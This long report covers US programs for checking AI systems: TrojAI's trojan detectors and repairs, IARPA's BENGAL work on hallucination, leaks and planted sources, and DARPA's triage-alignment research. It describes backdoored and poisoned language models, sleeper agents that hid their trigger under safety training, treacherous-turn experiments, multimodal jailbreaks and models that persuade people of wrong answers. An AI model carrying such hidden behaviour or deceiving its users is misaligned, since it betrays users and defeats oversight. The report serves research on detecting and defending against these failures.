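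NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.69, while one that gives a wrong answer 99.9 percent probability scores 6.9 on that model, ten times as much. Teams therefore spent a lot of time capping their detectors' confidence, which did not help them find trojans. The program eventually switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

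### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's weights without running the model. The inspector starts with models known to be clean or trojaned. Software computes summary figures for each layer of every model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A simple classifier learns which combinations of figures tend to go with trojans. The inspector then computes the same figures for the suspect model and gives them to the classifier.

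Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, explained one reason why this can work. In the last layer of an image classifier, each category has its own row of weights. Suppose a trojan makes the model label any image with the trigger as a stop sign. The stop-sign category then has to accept a much wider range of images than the others, which tends to leave its row with an unusually large total. If five categories have totals of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.5, a standard check for a single outlier divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbor by the whole range:

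Q = (6.5 − 2.2) ÷ (6.5 − 1.9) = 0.93.

With only five values, a result above about 0.71 is suspicious.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 at detecting backdoors in models that spot malicious PDF files, and its software took only about ten minutes to check the whole set of models.

An attacker can make models harder to compare by shuffling the neurons in a layer along with their connections, without changing how the model behaves. Networks trained from different random starting points are also hard to compare, because corresponding neurons end up in different places. One team therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing them. On small networks that read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one group of traffic-sign models, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because those models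 had started from the same pretrained network and the positions of their weights carried useful information.

Trojans are harder to detect in larger models, where their effect can be spread across more weights. If a trigger has to raise a category's score by 10, each weight must contribute about 0.1 when the change is spread over 100 weights, but only 0.00001 when it is spread over a million, an amount easily lost in the ordinary variation between models. ICSI found that detection got worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger, though the team cautioned that the larger models also differed in design. A larger model also produces more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and each of those takes more computation to train.

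### Searching for the trigger

The other main method, trigger inversion, runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software picks a category t that the attacker might have chosen and takes some clean images x. It then looks for a patch, described by a pattern p and a mask m that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. A typical version adjusts p and m to make this sum as small as possible:

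average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ · (size of m)

The error L is small when the model f labels the patched images as t. The second term favors small patches, and λ sets how strongly. The software repeats the search for every category. A large enough patch can produce any answer, since a big picture of a stop sign will make most images look like stop signs. The category an attacker chose usually needs a much smaller patch than the rest, so the inspector compares the patch sizes.

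This gives the inspector a suspected trigger to try on new images, which weight analysis can't provide, but it takes far more computing. A model with 100 categories needs 100 searches, or 9,900 if the trojan might turn only one category into another. K-Arm, a tool from Purdue University's team, cut the time by 62 to 99 percent by focusing on the categories where the patch was small or shrinking quickly.

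Scanners have even more combinations to check in object detectors, which find and label many things in one picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN first narrowed the search to the most likely categories and parts of the image, and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text poses a different problem because software can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Purdue's PICCOLO got around this by feeding the model a blend of every word in the vocabulary and adjusting the proportions. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the words that came to dominate the blend. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

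For language models that write whole answers, Purdue searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Its tool BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer, adding it after each of a set of ordinary prompts. If the model then continues with the same sentence whatever the prompt, that sentence may be the trojan's response. BAIT depends on the trojan having a fixed response, so it would probably miss a trojan that made the model subtly worse at its job.

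Attackers can also design trojans to defeat these searches. Some of the program's researchers built one that evaded trigger inversion and still worked as intended.

### High scores on familiar models

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in seven rounds. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
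| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The most informative comparison is between the two object-detector rounds. In August 2022, all the models were trained on one dataset and used one of two designs, so the practice models used to train a classifier covered nearly all the variation in the test. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs, and weight analysis did much worse. Trigger inversion did only slightly worse, perhaps because it examines each model's behavior directly.

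NIST looked for the same problem by rerunning detectors from each of three early image rounds on the other rounds' models. SRI International's detectors from February 2021 did well on that round but poorly on the two before it. Detectors from Purdue's group performed more consistently across rounds. Some submissions also did very well on the practice models but badly on the hidden ones from the same round. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which software memorizes its examples instead of learning a general rule.

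The hidden test could catch only some of that kind of overfitting, because NIST built the hidden models the same way as the practice ones. A buyer with a model from an unknown source has no matching set of practice models. Encouraging exceptions include SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which scored 0.98 in a new simulated environment without retuning, and BAIT, which got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised language-model test.

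The language-model round was also easier because NIST accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four teams' detectors ranked the 12 test models perfectly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reran those detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because their triggers were less reliable. The detectors' performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to about chance.

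Twelve models are too few for precise conclusions, and the drop may not generalize. When the same researchers tried less reliable trojans in an earlier question-answering round, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. The result still matters because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. A trigger that works 30 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries.

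### False alarms and natural trojans

About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. Among the models that a company might download, the share is probably far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a batch of 100,000 models:

- 100 have trojans, and the detector flags 90 of them.
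- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, are correct. In a test set where half the models are trojaned, about 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For even half of its alarms to be correct in the larger batch, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean models.

A small test can't establish an error rate that low. If six of the 12 language models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 26 percent chance of flagging none of them. One practical approach is to screen models first with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then run trigger inversion on the ones it flags. Trigger inversion can produce a trigger that people can check.

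Some false alarms point to a real flaw. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and then behave as if someone had planted a trigger in it. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan. Their example is a model that classifies satellite images and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An enemy who knew this could build a soccer field on a military base to disguise the base as a school.

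Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory measured how strong such accidental triggers are. They searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign models from the September 2022 round misread a sign. On trojaned models, some searches rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas NIST's planted triggers almost always worked. This gap helps distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones, but an attacker could close it by using a less reliable trigger.

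Purdue's Ex-Ray instead compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two categories. If the trigger only adds features that already distinguish real trucks from real cars, for example, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Combined with one existing scanner, Ex-Ray improved accuracy by 17 to 41 percent.

An investigator looking for sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted the flaw. An army deciding whether to use the model may care more about whether an enemy could exploit the flaw, so an alarm about a natural trojan can be useful to it.

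### Removing a trojan

A buyer who finds a trojan can discard the model or try to repair it. TrojAI's teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, blurring images to remove the fine patterns in a trigger, and changing the model itself. In a method called Selective Amnesia, researchers retrain the model on randomly chosen labels until it can no longer perform its task and the trojan no longer works. They then retrain it for the task on a small set of correctly labeled examples.

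NIST scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 10 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

For image classifiers, SRI built a network that corrects the model's internal activity when an input seems to carry a trigger. It scored about 0.95. Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard in December 2024, the best repair scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of NIST's own example program, and triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time afterward. Another entry cut the trigger success rate to about 40 percent, but its repaired models scored 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing, on a general-knowledge test with four choices per question.

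Even a much better repair would leave the buyer unsure whether the model had a trojan. NIST could measure how well the triggers still worked because it had planted them, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a model without a trojan from one whose trigger hasn't appeared yet. Retraining on clean examples may not remove the trojan, because clean examples never activate it. Repairs also tend to reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was already clean.

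Detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. Reese and colleagues took this work as a reason to study repair, since a repair might disable a trojan that nobody has detected.

### Larger models and hidden aims

TrojAI did not cover the models that now matter most. Its testers built models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above about 7 billion among the gaps, along with reasoning models and AI agents. The April 2024 language models also used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed text as responses. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute have since shown that a trojan can react to a whole subject, such as computer science, so there is no particular phrase to search for.

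A model may get harder to inspect as it grows without getting harder to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trojan in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The trojan only made the models produce gibberish, and planting more dangerous behavior might take more poisoned documents.

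In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorize the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then tests the fragments as possible triggers. SRI had used a related idea in TrojAI, looking for text that a model had memorized unusually well, and ranked every poisoned model in the official test set above every clean one. Microsoft's scanner works best on trojans that produce a fixed response, so it shares one of BAIT's main limits.

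Some researchers plant trojans to study models that might hide their aims. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

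TrojAI's testers tried to get such behavior to arise without planting it. They focused on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds that rewarded this, but no agent learned it on its own, though the testers could easily plant it. Results from such simple worlds are weak evidence about whether a capable model would develop the behavior.

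Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute produced one of the program's more promising results. They recorded the internal activity h of trojaned language models and averaged it separately for inputs that did and did not set off the trojan. The difference between the two averages is a direction v, and v · h gives a score for any new input. For the typical trojan, scores from the best layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. But computing v requires examples of the trojan in action, and nobody has such examples for a model's hidden aim.

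Researchers also tried a method that doesn't need labeled examples. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and on a model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully", then looked for a feature that responded to the trojan. They found no convincing one, because the harmless word "talkative" produced similar differences between the models.

A model with a hidden aim might not have a single trigger. It could react to many different signs that it was not being checked and do something different each time, so there would be no small patch or repeated sentence to find. In that respect it would be more like a natural trojan, which also arises without anyone planting it. TrojAI's scoring treated natural trojans as clean, so a detector lost points for finding one.

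## How do language models fail intelligence analysts?

Language models can fail an intelligence analyst even if nobody has hidden a trojan in them. They make up facts, present one side of a disputed story, reveal information the user isn't cleared to see, and repeat what an adversary has planted in their sources. IARPA set up the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) program to measure and reduce these failures. Its teams have published little so far, and most of that work is on models smaller or older than the ones an analyst would want to use.

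### A quick program with a slow start

IARPA presented BENGAL to bidders in October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tim McKinnon, the first program manager, wanted intelligence agencies to use large language models as well as guard against them. He said in IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) that without safe ways to adopt them, "we will miss out on opportunities" to make intelligence work more effective.

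McKinnon (2023), in *BENGAL Program Overview*, called the program a "super seedling", a short exploratory effort that IARPA uses when a technology is changing fast. It was to have two twelve-month phases, pay each team up to $4 million, and start in summer 2024. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that IARPA's director, Rick Muller, told a conference that year that the agency had chosen its teams. But IARPA's *BENGAL*, the current program page, dates the two years of work from 2026 and names a new manager, Steven Rieber, without explaining the delay. By that date, more than two years had passed since the call for proposals.

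The lead performers are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is the tester. IARPA hasn't published the size of the awards. If the 2023 cap still holds, the five teams together can receive at most $20 million.

The program's aims have also changed. IARPA's fact sheet *BENGAL* (December 2023) listed bias, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information, and poisoned sources as topics. The current page omits bias, although the program's name still begins with the word. The page doesn't explain why. Perhaps no winning team proposed to study bias, or perhaps the subject became less welcome after the change of administration in 2025.

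### Why small errors matter so much

Officials who read an intelligence report usually can't see the evidence behind it, so they depend on the analyst's account of how good that evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' standard for analysis, calls for analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumption. It also defines words of probability, so that "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance.

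According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), language models tend to state false things with unwarranted confidence, and they probably use words of uncertainty less consistently than people do. If a model writes "likely" about claims that turn out to be true 40 percent of the time, and an analyst copies the word into a report, the reader will think the chance is better than even.

If each claim in a language model's 20-claim summary has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of such summaries (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain at least one error. The analyst has to check all 20 claims to be sure of finding any errors, which may use up much of the time the model saved.

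Analysts also cannot rely on false answers sounding less convincing than true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models and people tried to persuade participants to accept an answer. The models succeeded 83 percent of the time and the people 65 percent. The human persuaders did clearly better when they argued for the truth, but the models did only marginally better. The participants were not trained analysts, who might be harder to persuade.

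Few studies of AI for open-source intelligence, which relies on public material such as news and social media, examine human review. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) counts four main papers on human review, compared with fourteen on collecting information and twelve on analyzing it.

### Invented facts and useful guesses

An analyst might give a model forty local news reports about an explosion at a fuel depot near a disputed border and ask for a summary. The summary could include the sentence "The defense ministry confirmed a drone attack" even though no report mentions a confirmation. This is a hallucination, a plausible statement with no basis in the evidence.

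One remedy is to let the model state only what it can quote from a document, but analysts also need inferences. If several reports mention that the ministry moved air-defense units to two other depots that night, the model might infer that the ministry feared more attacks. No document contains that statement, so the rule would block it along with the invented confirmation. BENGAL's teams are supposed to catch inventions like that confirmation while keeping the inferences.

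Columbia and the University of Illinois are working on this in a project called CEDAR. Adams (2026), in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, describes one of its methods, which follows how consistent a model's answers remain at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model gives each possible next token a score z and chooses it with

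probability proportional to e^(z/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two dates for the explosion. The table shows how often it would pick the one with the higher score.

| Lead in score | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 99.8% | 82% |
| 1 point | 73% | 56% |

A date the model strongly favors remains its most likely answer as the temperature rises, while a weakly favored date soon has close to a 50% chance. Dilek Hakkani-Tur, one of the Illinois researchers, said that tracking answers across temperatures works better than standard measures based on entropy, or how widely the answers vary. She also acknowledged that no current method can detect a model that is confidently wrong at every temperature. This is because a wrong date could also have the 6-point lead shown in the table if the model learned it from many false articles.

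Hakkani-Tur's group also found that models agree more readily with earlier statements in a conversation when the statements appear to come from a human. If an analyst mentions a hunch early on, the model may later repeat it as a finding. The researchers are trying to prevent this by attributing the statements to software agents or by turning the conversation into a plain list of facts. Adams gives no figures for either finding and doesn't name the models, so it is unclear how large the effects are or whether the newest models show them.

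### One side of a disputed event

In the depot example, the government blames separatists and the opposition blames poor maintenance. A model could describe the sabotage claim at length and mention poor maintenance in half a sentence at the end. Every statement in the summary might be accurate, so a check for invented facts would miss the imbalance.

IARPA's original plan suggested measuring such bias against a particular collection of texts. For example, if half the reports blame maintenance but only a tenth of the summary discusses it, the model has underrepresented that explanation relative to the reports. The reports may be one-sided too, so half is not necessarily the right share. McKinnon also wanted tools that would show analysts how a particular group might interpret an event, or that would look for blind spots in the analysts' own questions.

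The wording of a question can also bias a model's answer. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) tested six AI systems on software engineering dilemmas, with and without cues that commonly bias people. All six tended to change their decisions when the cues were present. The effect was 5 to 12 percent for some biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant starting figure, but up to 70 percent for others, including hindsight bias (judging a past decision by its outcome). The systems didn't always disclose the cue's influence. These percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to intelligence work, but hindsight bias is an obvious danger for anyone using a model to review a past intelligence failure.

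General tests could easily miss problems like these. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) notes that earlier studies found limited bias in average conversations but more in particular subjects. Intelligence analysis is a specialized subject with few outside testers, so the disappearance of this topic from BENGAL is a loss.

### Secrets assembled from harmless answers

A model given both public and secret documents can leak a secret without quoting it. Suppose an intelligence agency has an informant who attended a closed meeting of twenty officials. Someone without clearance asks the model who was there, which of them handle fuel contracts, and which of those went abroad the following week. The answers cut the list from twenty names to six and then to one. Each answer might be harmless by itself, but together they identify the informant.

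The simplest protection is to show the model only what the user is allowed to see. But then the model can't tell an analyst that a secret report contradicts a public one, and the agencies want people to share information more freely. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), the draft call for proposals, therefore asked for ways to estimate whether a series of questions is getting close to revealing a secret. It also invited methods for removing every clue to a secret from a document while preserving the rest of its meaning, and making a trained model "unlearn" a sensitive document.

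IARPA ruled out filtering the model's outputs. A filter that examines one answer at a time would miss answers that identify the informant only when combined. Unlearning may also fail, because a model may still be able to reconstruct a removed report from the information it retains. BENGAL has no public results on this topic yet.

### Sources that an adversary has planted

An adversary could create a news site, publish a false account of an explosion, and have ten other sites copy it. A model that counts sources would find eleven in agreement, although the ten copies add no evidence. IARPA therefore wanted methods that measure corroboration, infer a source's aims, and rate its reliability.

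*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which language models reproduced human ratings of source reliability moderately well. It criticizes earlier experiments for treating sources as simply right or wrong, when an analyst has to use many that fall in between.

It is harder to test whether a model uses such judgments properly. Rewarding a model for following any document it receives teaches it to believe planted ones, while rewarding suspicion may teach it to ignore real news. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (November 2026) proposes asking a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false one, and with too little evidence to decide. A model that changes its answer for 90 percent of the true updates and 85 percent of the false ones is merely easy to persuade. The paper lists the choice between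 conflicting sources first among the field's unresolved questions, so newer models have not solved the problem.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the clearest BENGAL publication so far, bears on this topic indirectly. It presents a detector of AI-written text that provides explanations for its decisions. An analyst might use such a detector to spot a network of machine-written news sites, although the researchers tested theirs on general text and academic peer reviews.

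The researchers started with Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and used sparse autoencoders to break its internal activity into features. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read passages that activated each feature and wrote a description of at most 20 words. To check each description, the researchers had Gemini use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. They kept a feature only if the predictions and the real responses had a rank correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical order. A simple classifier then computed a weighted sum of the remaining features, so a user can see which ones contributed most to a verdict.

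The classifier was trained on about 610,000 English documents written by people and 41 language models. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each of three detectors caught when set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human-written texts.

| Detector | Texts like the training data | Less familiar texts (COLING test set) | Less familiar texts (RAID test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b retrained as a detector, with no explanations | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
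| Classifier using grammar, punctuation and similar clues | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Classifier using described features | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

The retrained model was best on familiar material and much worse elsewhere, probably because it had learned quirks of its training set. The described features held up better, but only when the team took them from the ordinary version of Gemma. Features taken from the retrained detector caught just 49.1 percent on the COLING test set.

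The AI-written text in the peer-review data comes only from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those results don't establish that the method would catch text from the best models of 2026. Analysts also can't judge whether a story is true by whether AI wrote it, because honest newspapers may use AI to write true stories and adversaries can pay people to write false ones.

Another paper deals with attacks that combine pictures and words. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, credit an IARPA contract without naming the program. One of them, Heng Ji, also works on CEDAR, so BENGAL probably paid for some of the research. In these attacks, the image and the text each look harmless, but together they get the model to do something unsafe. The defense runs the model on the text alone, the image alone and both together,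 and compares its predictions for the first token of the answer. One of its four measures is

S = [H(text) + H(image)] ÷ 2 − H(both),

where H is the model's uncertainty about that token. Normally the picture and the words clarify each other, so S is positive. If the combination leaves the model more uncertain, S falls below zero, which may be a sign of an attack.

The researchers trained the detector only on 10,000 ordinary pairs of images and questions, so that it would not depend on recognizing known attacks. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from over 90 percent to under 15 percent and reduced usefulness by less than 3 percent. They used open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attacks were meant to get forbidden answers out of a model, not to give an analyst a false report.

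Penn's *NSF-SciFy* (2025) lists the same IARPA contract number as the text-detector paper. It is about extracting scientific claims from descriptions of government research grants, which has little to do with the failures BENGAL was meant to study.

### What BENGAL can establish without a common test

Each BENGAL team chooses its own problem, supplies its own data, and sets its own measures and targets, which it must justify against the best existing methods. The program has no shared tasks, unlike TrojAI, with its hidden test models and public leaderboard. The 2023 plan called for three tests in each phase, with independent testers repeating each team's evaluation.

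Los Alamos can therefore confirm that a method works as its inventors claim on their own data. It can't easily tell whether Columbia's way of catching hallucinations is better than another team's. A team that designs its own test may also unintentionally favor its own method. The Explainable AI program had the same problem after it dropped its common tests.

The looser format helps when nobody yet knows what to measure. A fair summary of a disputed event has no answer key, unlike TrojAI's planted triggers. A common test written in 2023 would also have been badly out of date by the time work began. IARPA tried to keep the methods from becoming outdated by requiring them to work across different language models and versions. McKinnon described the goal as moving an idea "from disbelief to doubt", which is about as much as each team can do with two years and $4 million. A full program is one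 possible next step.

IARPA compared the finished tools to an anti-virus scan, which suits trojans better than the other problems BENGAL covers. A scanner can look for the signature of a known virus, but the wording of "the ministry confirmed a drone attack" doesn't show whether the ministry did so.

### Why not leave this to the AI companies?

Frontier companies, which train the most capable models, have strong commercial reasons to reduce hallucinations and poisoned answers. They also have far more money. Even $20 million over two years is about a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025 alone. The companies can also change how they train a model, whereas an outside team usually has to work with the finished model.

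IARPA barred BENGAL's teams from sensitive data and told them to build unclassified imitations, which a company could also do. The teams therefore can't test models on analysts' real tasks and secret material, a limitation usually attributed to companies. The agencies themselves are better placed to run realistic tests. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models. The NSA also wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). The agency could test models on that data directly, though it would probably keep the results secret.

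A stronger argument for BENGAL is that it funds research that companies might neglect. An agency that buys models from several suppliers needs tools that work on all of them, but a company gains little from a tool that works equally well on its competitors' models. Most customers also don't need a model that hides an informant's identity across a long series of questions.

In practice, the companies' work overlaps with the agencies'. Four of the six researchers on the text-detector paper were at Google DeepMind, and the first author, from Penn, did the work as a student researcher there. The team used Google's language models and started with sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained. IARPA's money may have helped direct the work toward a problem that interests analysts, but Google supplied much of the staff and technology.

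## Can an algorithm be aligned with a human decision-maker?

DARPA's In the Moment program, like BENGAL, deals with questions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first after an attack. Its researchers can steer an algorithm to choose roughly as a particular person would, at least between a few listed options. In the researchers' tests, military medics preferred algorithms that matched their own priorities. There is much less evidence that those algorithms should make the decisions.

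### Decisions that experts dispute

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (March 2022) announced the In the Moment program, managed by Matt Turek. Testers usually grade an AI system against answers that people agree on, but experienced medics disagree in hard triage cases. Turek took his solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so testers check whether a program's line falls within the range of the experts' lines. In the Moment would similarly measure how trusted experts' decisions vary and see where an algorithm's decisions fall among them.

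DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, asked for algorithms that could make "human-off-the-loop" decisions, meaning decisions without human supervision. It defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. Turek later said he also expected versions that a human could override.

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) named the teams. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure how people decide, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms. CACI would run the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses would handle policy and ethics.

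DARPA planned to spend 24 months on triage by small units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events. By October 2024 the program manager was Patrick Shafto, who also runs AI Quantified. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and expanded into cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system running.

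### From a medic's choices to a profile

The researchers first look for attributes, the traits that lead experts to choose differently. They then give each person a series of probes, short scenarios that force a choice, and build a profile from the answers.

Suppose an explosion injures one soldier and a second explosion injures another ten minutes later. The first soldier has a 30 percent chance of surviving if a medic treats him first, and the second has an 80 percent chance. One medic cares mostly about survival odds and another about who was hurt first. The table puts the medics' profiles and the two options on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

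| | Survival odds | Hurt first |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of the medic who weighs survival odds | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Profile of the medic who weighs who was hurt first | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Option: treat the first casualty | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Option: treat the second casualty | 0.8 | 0.0 |

One of Kitware's methods, which Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steerable Pluralism*, has a language model score each option on each attribute. Ordinary software then picks the option closest to the profile, using

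distance = √[(difference in survival odds)² + (difference in hurt first)²].

For the medic who weighs survival odds, the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 for treating the first casualty and √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 for treating the second, so the software picks the second. For the other medic, the distances are 0.1 and about 1.03, so it picks the first.

Real people are less consistent than this. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how often a person leans each way. They compare the person's distribution P with the algorithm's distribution Q using a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

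JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. DARPA wanted an alignment score from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment). A natural choice is 1 − JSD, though Cohn and colleagues don't give their exact conversion.

In a simplified version with only two kinds of choice, suppose a medic picks the casualty with better odds in nine cases out of ten. An algorithm that does so in eight out of ten scores 0.99. One that does so in only one out of ten still scores 0.47, which seems high for an algorithm that usually makes the opposite choice.

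The score also compares overall habits, not decisions about particular patients. If the medic and the algorithm each favor better odds half the time, the score is a perfect 1 even if they disagree about every patient.

### Language models with adjustable priorities

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested whether a prompt could change a model's priorities. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios and labeled the options high or low on one of six attributes:

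- following protocol
- treating people equally
- avoiding risk
- staying with the current patient
- favoring patients who behaved well
- doing the most good overall

In one scenario, an ambulance worker is loading a wounded man when she learns that the man is a robber who shot a store clerk. The clerk is hurt just as badly, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Taking the robber counts as a high score for staying with the current patient.

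The researchers told each model what an attribute meant and whether to make choices that were high or low in it. Accuracy was the share of choices whose label matched the instruction, averaged over the six attributes. A model with no instruction scores 50 percent on average, because each answer matches either the high target or the low one.

The researchers also tried a form of voting in which they asked for five answers under the wanted instruction and five under the opposite one, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose a model picks option A three times and B twice when told to be fair, but picks A all five times when told to be unfair. A gets 3 − 5 = −2 votes and B gets 2 − 0 = 2, so B wins. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to pick A under either instruction. Asking for more answers under the wanted instruction alone did not help.

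| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 48% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | 78% | 85% |

These figures, which average the results for high and low targets, show that three of the four models could follow a clear instruction about values. The evaluation didn't test whether any model could predict a real medic's choices, because the scenario writers supplied the labels and meant them to be obvious. Some attributes also had very few scenarios, with only three for following protocol.

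*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used the same scenarios with newer models. With instructions alone, four general models scored between 66 and 75 percent, and the largest (70 billion parameters) did no better than one with 7 billion. All four are far behind the best models of late 2026, which might follow such instructions more reliably.

*ALIGN* also gives an example of successful steering. In the scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without an instruction, the model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When told to favor patients with more moral merit, it treats the other person first.

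Profiles that combine several attributes are harder to match. Adams and colleagues tested their scoring method on general questions with profiles of up to six moral values. Even a 70-billion-parameter model picked the best match only 59 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The same model reached 68 percent on profiles of preferences such as helpfulness and brevity, compared with 57 percent when the researchers described the profile in the prompt instead.

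### Would a medic hand over the decision?

In the program's main test, participants first answer questions that probe their own priorities. They then see decisions by several decision-makers, without being told who or what each one is. They rate how much they trust each one and choose which should handle similar cases.

Cohn and colleagues described the first full trial, in which 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics reviewed decisions about saving the most lives and about patients' later quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team blamed this partly on having only about 12 probes per attribute, when its analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50.

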